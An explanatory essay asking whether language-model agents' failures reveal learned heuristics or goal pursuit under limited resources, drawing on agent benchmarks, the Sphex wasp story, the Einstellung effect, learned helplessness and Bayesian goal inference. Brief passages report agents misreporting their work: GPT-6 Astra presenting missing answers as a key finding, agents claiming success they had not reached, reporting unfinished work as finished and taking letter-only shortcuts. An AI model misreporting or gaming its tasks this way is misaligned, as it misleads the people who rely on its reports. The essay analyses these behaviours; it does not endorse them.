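# Can an AI agent's failures show whether it runs on learned heuristics or pursues goals with limited resources?

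## What are the two explanations, and when does a failure count as evidence between them?

A language-model agent is a program that carries out a task one action at a time, using a large language model (a neural network trained to continue text) to write each action. Software around the model, called a scaffold, runs the action, such as a web search, a command or a file edit, then adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again. The cycle ends when the model writes a final answer or the scaffold reaches a step limit. In a long-horizon task, many steps depend on earlier ones, and the whole task would often take a skilled person hours.

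Agents built on different models fail at long-horizon tasks in some of the same ways. Some repeat an action that has already failed, while others give up with time left, take a shortcut that meets only the letter of the instructions, or report unfinished work as finished. People who study agents draw opposite conclusions from these failure patterns. Some infer that an agent is a collection of learned skills with no general, goal-directed process behind it. Others point out that people and animals also repeat failed actions, give up and cut corners while pursuing goals, because their time and memory are limited.

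The strongest current models still fail at some tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, tests models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models such tasks in November, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The six included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and even the two models that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities fell short.

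An earlier round included one such failure. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the round's 11 tasks in five areas, from graphic design to research on data centres. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would receive, and made one attempt per task without human help. The leading models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and fell short on open-ended work such as designing informative experiments and interpreting results. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget, the amount of text they could produce, too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do.

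Two explanations fit this mistake, and both are easy to come up with. Perhaps the model has a learned routine for writing up experiments (find the striking number, call it a finding) and nothing that checks whether the routine suits the case. Or perhaps it was trying to write a good report, had one attempt, and put too little of its effort into checking the set-up.

### Skill bundles, bounded optimizers and mixtures

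A skill bundle is a system whose competence comes from many learned responses to specific situations, with no general process for selecting actions by their expected results. A bounded optimizer has a general process that selects actions by how well it expects them to serve a goal, using limited time, memory, knowledge and computation.

Both explanations involve heuristics. A heuristic is a rule that takes little computation and often gives a good action without working out the consequences, such as running a program again after an unexplained crash. A skill bundle may contain thousands of them. A bounded optimizer needs them too, since working out the consequences of every step would use up its resources before it acted. Seeing an agent follow a heuristic therefore does little to show which explanation is right. It matters more whether the agent has some way of dealing with a case that its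 heuristics handle badly. It might form a plan, meaning a represented sequence of future actions, or carry out a search, in which it generates several possible plans, estimates their results and chooses among them.

Some people on the discussion forum LessWrong defend a mixed view, in which a mind is mostly heuristics with a slower general process on top. They apply it first to people, arguing that most people run on shallow patterns most of the time and rarely reason deliberately, and that some never do so in whole areas of life, such as their friendships or their politics. If that is right, a foolish mistake may show only that the general process was idle at that moment, so single failures are much less informative. The yes-or-no question also becomes a harder one about when the general process engages and how much of the behaviour it controls.

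The answer matters for predicting what an agent will do in situations unlike its training. A skill bundle should do well in situations similar to those it has learned, but its performance should drop, perhaps abruptly, as situations become less familiar. Its developers can repair a failure by training on more cases of the same kind, but they should expect little improvement elsewhere. A bounded optimizer should remain competent in unfamiliar settings, and extra time or memory should help it on many tasks at once. It would also pursue the same goal in those settings, even one its developers never intended.

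### The argument from surprising failures

The LessWrong essay *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* argues that models lack generality, citing mistakes by models from early 2025 and before. In one test, models had to find the fewest moves needed to reach a target arrangement in a sliding puzzle with six named pieces on nine squares. Claude Sonnet 3.7 made illegal moves, and pieces disappeared from its diagrams and then reappeared. GPT-4.5 said a 30-move solution was the shortest possible, but an online solver found one with 15 moves. Yet when Claude was first asked in general terms how to solve such a puzzle, it named a suitable algorithm. It was then given the same concrete puzzle, and it wrote and ran code that found the 15-move solution.

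The essay grants that a little training on each of these puzzles would enable language models to solve them all. But it argues that what the models had already learned should have been enough, so the failures reveal an inability to generalize. To explain this, it quotes Thane Ruthenis, another contributor to the forum, who thinks that language models retrieve the closest "template" problem from a vast store and fill in the details, whereas people can build a new model of the problem in front of them. A system that works as Ruthenis thinks language models do is a skill bundle in the terms used above.

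The sliding puzzle is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because both explanations fit it. The model had the relevant knowledge, and rewording the question brought it out. A bundle of heuristics that responds to a question's surface wording would behave this way, since a request for a method would trigger methods and a request for moves would trigger moves. An optimizer would also behave this way if it misjudged how hard the puzzle was and limited its effort.

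Other contributors to the forum reply that agents have been getting better at long tasks and that training in many varied environments should produce skills that transfer. The sceptics expect each round of training to slightly extend the length of task a model can handle, at steeply rising cost, without the model ever learning a compact method that works at any length. Another reply is that better scaffolds can greatly reduce problems such as loops. People have had millennia to build tools and institutions around human weaknesses, while builders of agents had had about two years at the time of that exchange.

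A third contributor shares the pessimism but doubts that length is the obstacle. This contributor thinks agents struggle with the many interconnected facts specific to a project, which appear nowhere on the internet and which the model can hold only in its current input. Longer tasks usually involve more of these facts. Unlike an explanation based on length, however, this version of the sceptical view predicts that an agent could manage even a very long task if a newcomer could take it over at any point after a short look at the notes.

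The essay's examples are dated. Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the newest model's weaknesses are no longer simple errors or hallucinations, which makes them harder to describe. The vanishing puzzle pieces are evidence about today's agents only if the same deficit also causes subtler failures, such as the misread pilot experiment, which is possible but would need to be shown.

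### Two benchmarks, two diagnoses

Two teams have read through failed runs on similar tasks and sorted them by type, but their diagnoses conflict over planning.

*ULTRAHORIZON* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents three games in which an agent has to discover hidden rules by experiment. In the first, the agent moves around a ten-by-ten grid and works out how five kinds of lettered square affect its score and energy. In the second, it feeds letter sequences into a fixed chain of five transformations and tries to infer each one. The third is a simulated laboratory for breeding organisms that carry three sets of genes. Human participants scored higher than the five models tested, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Allowing more steps did not reliably help. GLM-4.5's best average on the grid was 7.30 points, with a budget of 125 steps, and it fell to 6.56 with 150.

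Luo and colleagues also varied the number of hidden rules on the grid. GLM-4.5 earned 34.4% of the available points with one rule and 5.62% with five. Because these are percentages of the available points, the score would not have changed if each of the five rules had been as hard to find as the single rule. The model seems to do much worse when it has to keep several open questions going at once.

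They trace the failures to two root causes. The first is "in-context locking", in which an agent fixes on its early assumptions and keeps to a narrow range of familiar actions. The second is gaps in basic capabilities, including logical reasoning, memory, tool use and multi-step planning. Their statistical evidence for locking is that GLM-4.5's token entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads probability across possible next tokens, fell during a run. This is weak support, because entropy would also fall in an agent that was learning the rules and had good reason to grow more certain.

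Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *ODYSSEYARENA*, reached a different conclusion about planning. Their four environments also have hidden rules. The agent must trade shares, run a power grid, install software packages that conflict, or switch on a set of lights whose switches affect one another. The best model they compared, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview (since superseded), lit all the lights in 44.17% of attempts, against 81.67% for people. The team read 47 of the model's failed runs and found an inability to plan in 2. In 38, the model settled early on a poor strategy without testing alternatives. In 27, it gathered the evidence it needed but failed to use it, and in 13 it kept repeating invalid actions despite negative feedback. The counts overlap because one run can fail in several ways.

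One team lists weak planning among the root causes, and the other finds it in about 4% of failed runs. Differences in the models and games may explain part of the gap, but different meanings of "planning" may explain more. Xu and colleagues mean forming a high-level plan, whereas the "effective multi-step planning" of Luo and colleagues could well include sticking to a plan and revising it. Any such coding of failures is also imprecise. An agent that enters the same invalid command twenty times has stagnated, has explored too little, and has perhaps lost track of what it tried. A reader has to choose among these labels but can't tell from the transcript which of them, if any, names the cause.

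Xu and colleagues got closer to a cause by giving several models the hidden rules of the lights game. The frontier models then succeeded almost every time, although the goal was the same and they still needed a correct sequence of moves. In this game, then, the models could string the steps together but could not find out how the lights worked. That fits a system that selects actions by their results once it knows what those results will be. It also fits a bundle of learned heuristics that includes a well-practised skill at logic puzzles, since training text contains many puzzles with the rules spelled out.

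To save space, Xu and colleagues' scaffold kept the record of actions and feedback but dropped the model's earlier reasoning, so the agent could no longer see why it had tried something. Luo and colleagues' scaffold kept at most 200 messages and discarded the oldest. Some of the memory failures may therefore reflect limits that the experimenters imposed.

On the power grid, people succeeded in 25% of attempts and Gemini 3 Pro Preview in 30%, though people did better when one success in four tries was enough (60% of tasks, against about 37% for Gemini). Because people have goals and still fail three times out of four, failure alone on this task cannot show whether a system has goals.

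### Weighing a failure

That last point is an instance of a general rule. A failure is evidence between two explanations only so far as one of them makes it more probable than the other does. The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number: the probability of the observation under the first explanation, divided by its probability under the second. Multiplying it by the earlier odds gives the new odds:

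odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

A ratio near 1 leaves the odds about where they were, however striking the observation may be.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a skill bundle would loop on a certain task with probability 0.6 and a bounded optimizer would do so with probability 0.5. The ratio is 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2. Someone who began with even odds should, after seeing the agent loop, move to odds of 1.2 to 1 in favour of the bundle, or from 50% to about 55%. The loop is only weak evidence for the bundle because it is almost as likely with a bounded optimizer.

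Suppose the experimenter then lets the agent think for longer before each action, and the loops disappear. For an agent that looped before, let the probability of this be 0.1 under the bundle and 0.6 under the optimizer (again invented). A learned response that the situation triggers should be the same after a delay, while an optimizer may have looped because it had too little computation. Researchers have found a game-playing network that paces back and forth in order to think. Since the loops are six times as likely to disappear under the optimizer, the odds in favor of the bundle fall from 1.2 to 0.2, which gives it a probability of about 17%.

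The second observation shifted the odds far more than the first, even though it was a success rather than a failure. The strength of that evidence depends on the 0.1 estimate. A bundle might contain a general habit of writing out reasoning whenever there is room for it, and that habit might break loops. If this raises the 0.1 to 0.4, the bundle's probability ends at 44% and the experiment provides rather little evidence. Most of the disagreement is about estimates like this one.

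Repeated loops by the same agent add little evidence about which explanation is right. The runs share one trained network, one scaffold and perhaps one prompt, so whatever caused the first loop will probably cause the rest. If, after the first loop, both explanations predict a second with probability 0.95, the ratio for that second loop is 1. Treating a hundred loops as separate pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 1.2, would wrongly multiply the odds by 1.2 to the hundredth power, about 83 million. A hundred loops establish that this agent loops on this task, but they leave the reason about as uncertain as one loop did. The 13 stagnating runs in the analysis by Xu and colleagues all come from one model with one way of recording its history, so they are much weaker evidence than one loop from each of 13 unrelated agents would be.

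Selection further weakens collections of failures as evidence. So many people use language models that someone will find an absurd mistake whichever explanation is true, and essays rarely mention the successes around it. Test sets can become skewed in the same way without anyone intending it. Hong and colleagues mention that Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its set because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. That was sensible for a test of what remains to be automated, but the remaining tasks over-represent what models do badly.

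### Explanations that fit everything

*Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* states that if later models pass all of its tests, this "will not update my position at all". The stated reason is partly convincing, since AI companies may train on the essay's examples, and a bundle of learned heuristics would then pass as easily as anything else. But if failing a test raises the probability that a model is such a bundle, then passing the same test under the same conditions must lower it. Publication changes the conditions, so each test is useful only about once. A critic who wants to keep learning from tests therefore needs fresh ones that developers have not seen, because otherwise no result can count against the critic's position.

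The opposite view, that the agent pursues goals with limited resources, can be just as hard to refute. Its defender can attribute any failure to a shortage of memory, time or knowledge and, when no shortage fits, suggest that the agent had another goal. GPT-6 Astra's misreading of its own experiment becomes quite rational if the aim was a report that looked finished. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a similar case, in which agents had to discover a training technique as good as one from a human-written paper they had never seen. The best of them achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, and the article's subtitle reads "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". Such a claim can be explained as a learned phrase for closing a report or as a low-effort way to get approval.

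Either explanation can turn out to be wrong if its defenders set its limits before looking at the agent's failures. Someone who thinks the agent runs on a bundle of learned heuristics should say which situations count as close to training, and therefore where competence ought to stop. Someone who thinks it pursues goals with limited resources should name the scarce resource and say roughly how much more of it would make the failure go away.

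Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that without commitments of this kind the problem has no solution, even with unlimited observation of behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* they divide an agent into a reward function *R*, which scores outcomes, and a planner *p*, which turns any reward function into a policy, a complete rule for what to do in every situation. The observer sees only the policy π. Every pair for which *p*(*R*) = π fits the observations perfectly, and there are always absurd pairs among them:

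- a perfectly rational planner, with a reward for doing exactly what π does;
- a perfectly anti-rational planner, which always picks the worst action, with the opposite reward;
- a planner that produces π whatever the reward is, with a reward that is the same everywhere.

More data cannot eliminate any of these pairs, because π already covers situations that nobody has observed yet. Preferring simpler pairs doesn't rule out the absurd ones either. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that they are about as simple as the simplest pair there is, measured by the length of the shortest program that describes each pair. An observer therefore has to make assumptions about how the agent plans. People do this without noticing when they infer one another's goals, even from plans that failed.

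The planner that ignores its reward is an extreme case of a skill bundle. The rational planner with the tailor-made reward is an optimizer with no limits and a bizarre goal, such as entering the same failed command twenty times. For an AI agent, at least, researchers can get some of the missing assumptions from sources other than its behaviour. They can look up the size of its memory in a configuration file and examine the network itself.

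A precise way to write down such assumptions is older than the theorem. In *Provably bounded-optimal agents* (1995), Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian objected that perfect rationality, always taking the best action, makes demands that no real machine can meet. They proposed to judge the program instead. Fix a machine *M*, a class of environments *E* and a measure of success *U*. Each program *l* that can run on *M* then earns some expected score *V*, and the bounded-optimal program is the one with the highest:

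*l*\* = argmax *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*, *U*), over all programs *l* that run on *M*

Time spent deliberating counts against the program because the environment keeps changing in the meantime. For example, if letters arrive quickly, an automated mail sorter can do worse with a slower, more accurate way of reading addresses. The definition also restricts when limited resources can explain a failure. If another program on the same machine would avoid a loop and do better overall, the machine's limits do not explain the loop.

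"Bounded optimizer" and "bounded-optimal" mean different things. A bounded optimizer selects actions by their expected results, though it may do so badly. A bounded-optimal program is the best one its machine can run, and on a small enough machine that may be a list of fixed rules, or a skill bundle. So performing as well as its hardware permits doesn't show that an agent pursues goals.

Changing a limit and observing the effect is more informative, but the result still needs careful interpretation. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Papailiopoulos (2026) studied agents that propose, test and improve solutions to research and engineering problems in runs of up to several days. Separate runs of the same agent on the same task often levelled off at very different scores, and each seemed to stay within one region of possible solutions, an "idea basin". Papailiopoulos periodically split the agent into parallel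 copies that kept its files but started with an empty chat history, then continued from the copy that scored highest. Over 13 tasks, with equal computation, this beat a single long run by 66.0% on a normalized average score and the best of several independent runs by 44.4%.

An old chat history could trap an agent under either explanation. A bundle of learned heuristics could keep responding to its own earlier text, and an optimizer could direct its limited attention to stale results. The method also combines fresh histories with repeated selection of the leading copy, and neither baseline has either feature, so the two margins cannot show how much of the gain came from forgetting. A gain of this size would favour one explanation only if that explanation alone had led its defenders to expect it.

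## Do people, animals and planning programs that have goals fail in the same ways?

In the earlier example of a looping agent, the probability that a bounded optimizer would loop was a guess. Biologists and psychologists can estimate it better, because they have spent more than a century running experiments that make animals and people get stuck in loops, miss solutions and give up. Computer scientists have also written planning programs that fail in recognizable ways while pursuing a goal the programmer gave them.

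### The wasp at the burrow

A well-known example of an animal stuck in a loop is a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. The female paralyses a cricket with her sting, drags it to her burrow and leaves it on the threshold. She goes in alone, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. In 1879 the French naturalist Henri Fabre described moving the cricket a few inches away while one of these wasps was in her burrow. She dragged it back to the threshold and went in alone again. He did this forty times, and she never took the cricket straight in.

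Writers on the mind took the wasp as proof that behaviour can look intelligent and still be mere routine. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such behaviour, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett kept returning to the story for thirty years. Both got it from an engineer, Dean Wooldridge, who told it in almost the same words in two books of the 1960s. Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced it back to Fabre and found that Fabre's results were mixed. In the first colony, every wasp he tested kept going back in. In a second colony, the wasps went back in two or three times and then dragged the cricket straight down. In a third place, they went back in every time. Fabre decided that the quick learners were exceptions, and most people who retold the story left them out.

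Later observers got results across this range. George and Elizabeth Peckham tested an American *Sphex* on several days, and each time she dropped the extra visit after four to seven repeats. The ethologist Gerard Baerends saw wasps of a related species repeat the visit up to twenty times before changing their behavior, while Walter Teschner saw only three or four repeats in another species. Jane Brockmann ran the most systematic test in 1985, moving the prey of 31 wasps to fifteen different positions in random order. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times, and ten stopped repeating it and dragged the prey in. Five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons.

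Going back into the burrow may also serve a purpose. Teschner noticed that some wasps use the burrow to turn round, so a wasp that skips the visit has to learn a new way of getting into position. Parasites are common around the nests, so a second inspection may be worthwhile. Brockmann thought that repositioning the prey and re-entering the burrow kept the prey from getting stuck on the way down.

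None of this establishes that a wasp has a goal. A response that weakens a little with each repetition would also stop after a few trials, even if the wasp had no idea what the cricket was for. Baerends and his wife found better evidence in how wasps feed their larvae. They gave wasps artificial plaster nests and changed the number of caterpillars stored inside. A wasp visits each nest without prey before she restocks it, and what she found on that visit altered how much she brought later that day and the next. Teschner watched a wasp on a sandy slope lose her caterpillar six times as she turned to grab it. On the seventh try she gripped it by the middle, hauled it above the hole and braked it with her legs while she turned.

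The same kind of insect can therefore loop in one small routine and adapt in others. Baerends explained this with a hierarchy of internal states, in which pulling in the prey is near the bottom and leaves few alternative movements to switch to. Wooldridge drew a conclusion about the whole animal from a loop in that one routine, and the observations do not support it. Fabre learned a lot about one wasp from his forty trials, but he learned more about the species by walking to another colony. A hundred loops by one AI agent are limited evidence in the same way.

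### A familiar solution hides a better one

People are clearer cases than wasps because an experimenter can tell them the goal. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins asked volunteers to measure out amounts of water with three jars. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) gives an example with jars of 21, 127 and 3 units and a target of 100. The solver fills the largest jar, then pours off 21 units once and 3 units twice, which leaves 100.

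Luchins gave participants five problems that could be solved by the same method, then two that also had a quicker solution. For example, with jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20, the practised method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but so does 23 − 3. *Inflexibility of Experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet) reports that over 80% of participants missed the quicker method. When Luchins then set a problem that only the quicker method could solve, 64% failed, compared with 5% in a group that had never practised the first method.

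Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from the German for a mental set. Crooks and McNeil gave people between 0 and 40 practice problems and found that flexibility fell steadily as the number rose. A learned response that strengthens with repetition would produce this pattern. So would a reasoner who sees less reason to look for another method after each success.

People don't become experts by solving water-jar problems for a few minutes, so Bilalić and colleagues adapted the experiment to chess. They showed strong players a position that could be won in five moves with the smothered mate, a sequence every trained player knows, or in three moves with a less familiar sequence. They asked the players to find the shortest win while thinking aloud, with no time limit. Players who missed the three-move win then saw almost the same position, with one piece moved so that the smothered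 mate no longer worked but the three-move win still did. Weaker players saw only this second position.

| Players | Standard deviations above the average player | Found the short win with the familiar one present | Found it with the familiar one removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | – | 63% |
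| Class B | 1 | – | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | – | 0% |

Every expert in the table could find the short win. With the familiar win on the board, International Masters did about as well as Class A players did without it, and Masters about as well as Class B players. The familiar idea lowered these experts' performance by roughly three standard deviations of skill, a gap so wide that the weaker player almost never wins a game. Grandmasters, the strongest group, all found the short win. A second experiment, in which players looked for the best move in different positions, gave similar results, so the effect does not depend on one famous checkmate.

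Bilalić and colleagues showed both solutions to twelve other strong players and asked them how many people at each level would find the shorter one. They guessed that 59% of Candidate Masters would find it, but none did.

All the players noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter win. Those who failed to find one searched for about as long (a median of 8 or 9 seconds) as those who succeeded (7 to 10), so laziness does not explain the misses. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) tracked players' eyes in another experiment, reported in *Why good thoughts block better ones*. The players said they were searching for a better solution, but they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the one they already had. The familiar idea interfered even after the experimenters had made it unworkable. In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, by the same researchers, players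 who had first seen the position with the smothered mate took 78 seconds to find the short win once the smothered mate was no longer possible. Equally strong players who had not seen the earlier position took 37 seconds.

These players had a goal, understood it and had the skill to reach it. They still settled on a worse solution and sincerely reported a search that, judging by their eye movements, they had hardly carried out. Xu and colleagues found that an agent had settled early on a poor strategy in most of its failed runs. This kind of failure is common among chess masters, so it is at most weak evidence that an agent lacks goals.

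Whether chess players choose a familiar move depends partly on how bad it is. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, set up positions where the familiar move was a blunder. All of the experts and most of the novices avoided it, and their attention gradually moved elsewhere. If the pattern on the board simply triggered a response, they would have played the familiar move as readily when it was a blunder as when it was good. Familiarity therefore seems to determine which move players think of first, while some check on consequences determines whether they play it. This check is good at detecting blunders but poor at noticing better alternatives. A large enough set of triggered responses could produce the same behavior, with one response for safe smothered mates and another for unsafe ones, but it would need a separate response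 for each way a familiar move can go wrong.

### Giving up as an inference

The classic experiments on giving up began with dogs. *Learned Helplessness* (Maier and Seligman, 1976) recounts that dogs given electric shocks they could not escape later failed to learn to escape in a different situation where escape was possible. A design with rats shows that the shocks alone do not cause this. One rat can switch off the shock by turning a wheel. A second, "yoked" rat receives exactly the same shocks, which end only when the first rat turns them off. A third gets no shocks. All three then go into a box where crossing to the other side stops the shock. Only the yoked rat fails to learn this, and it differed from the first rat only in having had no control over the earlier shocks.

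Huys, Vogelstein and Dayan, in *Psychiatry*, treat helplessness as a belief that an animal could reasonably form from such an experience: that repeating an action will not bring the same result again. Suppose an agent has tried an action *N* times, and *N*(*r*) of those tries gave the outcome *r*. Its estimate for the next try is

*P*(*r*) = [α × *B*(*r*) + *N*(*r*)] / (α + *N*)

where *B*(*r*) is the probability it would assign with no experience at all. The number α sets how little it trusts its experience. An agent with α near zero expects an action to do again what it did before, which is a belief in control. An agent with a large α expects its past results to tell it almost nothing.

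Suppose an action can earn 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 points, all equally likely at first, and the first try earns 5. An agent with α = 0.1 then puts the chance of another 5 at (0.02 + 1) / 1.1, or 93%. With α = 10, the chance is (2 + 1) / 11, or 27%, only slightly above the initial 20%. The first agent has good reason to explore, because once it finds an action that works, it can keep using it. The second values points just as much but has little reason to explore, because it could find the best action available and still not expect to benefit from it.

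Huys and colleagues concede that this is a crude measure of control. If every action reliably led to a shock, the outcomes would be perfectly predictable, but the animal would still be powerless. *Controllability and Resource-Rational Planning* (Lieder, Goodman and Huys, 2013) extends the idea from acting to thinking. In its model, mental effort is more worthwhile the more control an agent believes it has, so an agent that feels helpless should also plan less.

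*Causal inference and learned helplessness*, a recent paper by Hew and Bramley, tested the link between control and giving up in 93 people who played an online game with three sliders. Players could move two of the sliders and had to keep the third inside a target band, earning 5 points for each time step it spent there and losing 1 point for each intervention. Half of the groups had weak and unpredictable control during training, but everyone had good control in the test that followed. Players from the low-control groups still intervened less in the test, by an estimated 4.57 interventions, and those who also had a narrow target band scored no better than if they had left the sliders alone.

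The width of the band, which determined how easily rewards came, made no significant difference to how often people acted. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, by contrast, the frequency of rewards had mattered more than control. Hew and Bramley also found that helpless behaviour did not depend on how well players had worked out which slider affected which. Adding players' own ratings of how much control they had, along with several other measures, did not improve the predictions either. The experience of low control clearly led to less effort, but it is less clear whether it did so through a belief, since a learned response of leaving costly sliders alone, carried over from training, would produce the same drop.

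### Explaining errors by the cost of thinking

The models of helplessness start from a failure and look for limits under which a sensible agent would fail in just that way. Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths set out this approach as a general method in 2020, under the name resource-rational analysis. The analyst describes the problem that a mind has to solve, lists the strategies it could run and estimates what each costs in time and effort. The analyst then looks for the strategy with the highest value of

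expected benefit of the resulting actions − expected cost of the thinking

and compares its behaviour with what people actually do. If the two differ, the analyst revises the assumptions and tries again. Bounded optimality ranks the programs that a machine could run, and resource-rational analysis uses such a ranking to guess which one a mind does run.

A chess player who has found a win can be right to stop searching even when a shorter win exists. In an invented example, another minute of search has a 5% chance of finding a shorter win, which would be worth 1 point to the player, and the minute itself is worth 0.1 points. Searching would gain 0.05 points on average, which is less than the time is worth, so the player should stop.

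That would explain players who stop early, but not those in the eye-tracking experiment, who kept searching and looked at the wrong squares. An analyst could make the account fit them by assuming that it takes effort to move attention away from an idea already in mind. Critics of the method object that, with enough adjustable assumptions like this one, it can explain any error after the fact.

Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, describes how extra assumptions can act as a "protective belt" that can be blamed when a prediction fails. He argues that holding on to a belief in this way can be rational, so adding an assumption about limited resources doesn't prove bad faith. But the analyst still has to support that assumption. Defenders of resource-rational analysis can answer that it yields specific models, which data can refute even if nothing could refute the general idea of limited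 resources. This answer works when the added assumption predicts something other than the error it was meant to explain. The model of Lieder and colleagues does so, since it predicts how people's reaction times relate to helplessness, which an experiment could disprove. The assumption that shifting attention takes effort might likewise predict the extra 41 seconds that chess players needed once the smothered mate was no longer available, though this would be stronger evidence if someone had worked out the figure in advance.

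### Inferring a goal from a failed plan

A planning program's goal and limits are known because the programmer sets both. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes such a planner and a second program that infers the planner's goal from its moves. In one test world, an agent moves through a maze to collect one of three coloured gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key can be used only once.

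The planner repeats four steps:

1. It draws a random search budget, the number of situations it will examine before it acts. After each one it carries on with a probability of 0.95, and it stops the second time that chance goes against it. The average budget is 2 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 38.
2. It searches, examining the most promising situations first. Each situation *s* has a score *f*(*s*) = *c*(*s*) + *h*(*s*), where *c* is the cost of getting there and *h* is a rough estimate of the distance still to go. The planner picks *s* with a probability proportional to exp(−*f*(*s*)/γ). With a small γ it nearly always picks the best score, and with a larger one it picks more erratically.
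3. When the budget runs out, it takes the route to the last situation it picked and makes that its plan, even if the route stops well short of the gem.
4. It follows the plan without further thought until the plan ends or something unexpected happens. Then it draws a new budget and searches again.

The estimate *h* is a heuristic, and in the maze it ignores locked doors. It therefore rates a square just outside the gem's last door as excellent, whether or not the agent will have a key when it gets there. With a large budget, the planner would search far enough to discover that the key will be missing, but with a small one it acts before it gets that far.

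In one maze, this keeps the agent from reaching its goal, a blue gem behind more than one door. The agent picks up a key, walks past the door to the red gem and ignores two more keys at the bottom of the maze. It then uses its only key on the first door to the blue gem and gets stuck. A person watching can see both that the agent failed and that it was trying to reach the blue gem.

The observing program reaches the same verdict by Bayes' rule:

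*P*(goal | moves) = *P*(goal) × *P*(moves | goal) / (the sum of the same product over all the goals)

Suppose each of the three gems is equally likely to be the goal at the start. Using invented numbers, suppose a planner of this kind would open that first door with a probability of 0.30 if its goal were the blue gem, 0.02 if it were the red and 0.05 if it were the yellow. The probability that its goal is the blue gem is then 0.30 / 0.37, or 81%. Opening the door was a mistake even for an agent seeking the blue gem, but it is evidence for that goal because an agent seeking either of the other gems would have been less likely to do it.

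*P*(moves | goal) is hard to compute because the agent could have made a vast number of different partial plans. The observer program therefore keeps a collection of guesses, each pairing a gem with a partial plan. It extends the plan in a guess only when the agent has moved past the end of that plan. Guesses that match the agent's moves gain weight, and the observer occasionally discards poor guesses and tries new ones.

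Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared this with an older method, which assumes that the agent already knows the value of every move but sometimes chooses a worse one by mistake. In the maze with the wasted key, the older method rates the red gem as the most likely goal. It favours goals that take less time to reach, and once the key is gone, no gem can be reached, so its estimate stops changing. A third method, which assumes that the agent can always still reach its goal, ends up rating the three gems as equally likely.

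Eight people then watched ten paths through mazes, six of them inefficient or failed, and judged every few steps which gem the agent wanted. The new observer's estimates had a correlation of 0.89 with their average judgments. The older method's estimates had a correlation of 0.51, even though the researchers had helped it by letting it see the paths in advance. This was a small pilot, and it measured agreement with people who may share the new observer's assumptions about how agents plan.

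Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested those assumptions more directly on real players. Five people produced 30 paths each, and the researchers ran their observer on these paths without adjusting it to the individuals. Three quarters of the way along a path, the observer ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the maze, where guessing would give 33%. In a game of stacking lettered blocks to spell one of five words, it ranked the true goal first 73% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. The model was close enough to how people plan that it could usually recover their goals, though people surely don't plan by drawing a budget from this particular distribution.

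The next year, the same group added other kinds of mistakes to its model. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021), an agent can temporarily confuse its goal or carry out an action it had not planned. For example, an agent that means to spell "pear" may stack the blocks as "paer", notice the mistake, and rearrange them. Human observers concluded that the goal was "pear" as soon as the misspelled tower was complete. The older method rated "reap" as more likely because it takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

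Alanqary and colleagues showed 16 paths in each of two games, a maze and a word game played with blocks, and analysed the judgments of 18 people for the maze and 27 for the word game. The full model's correlations with those judgments were 0.87 for the maze and 0.86 for the word game. To see which parts of the model mattered, the researchers removed its sources of error one at a time. In the maze, versions that allowed only slips of action did slightly better than the full model on paths that contained only slips, but much worse on paths with a bad plan. The results were less clear in the word game, where planning mistakes took only a move or two to undo and the older method could account for them as slips.

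Someone who turns back for the keys one step out of the house has probably made a slip, but turning back at the bus stop is probably a sign of bad planning. People seem to make such distinctions with little awareness. When Alanqary and colleagues asked what had gone wrong in the word game, participants correctly identified slips of action only 20% of the time, yet they were good at inferring goals from the same paths.

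### Putting a habit model beside the planner

These programs infer which goal a planner has. They assume from the start that the agent is a planner, so they can't be used to test whether it is one. If a bundle of learned responses produced the path, the program will still divide 100% of its probability among the three gems. According to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues state theirs openly.

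They also ran the observer on agents that look up the value of each move in a precomputed table, with some noise, instead of searching as they act. It still ranked the true goal first in 82% of cases in the word game and 58% in the maze. A planner-based observer can therefore infer an agent's goal correctly even when the agent isn't planning as it acts, so a correct answer is little evidence of the mechanism behind the agent's behavior.

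To test for a skill bundle, a researcher would have to write a second model and let the two compete. For the planner, the probability of a path is the sum over possible goals:

*P*(path | planner) = sum over goals of *P*(goal) × *P*(path | planner with that goal)

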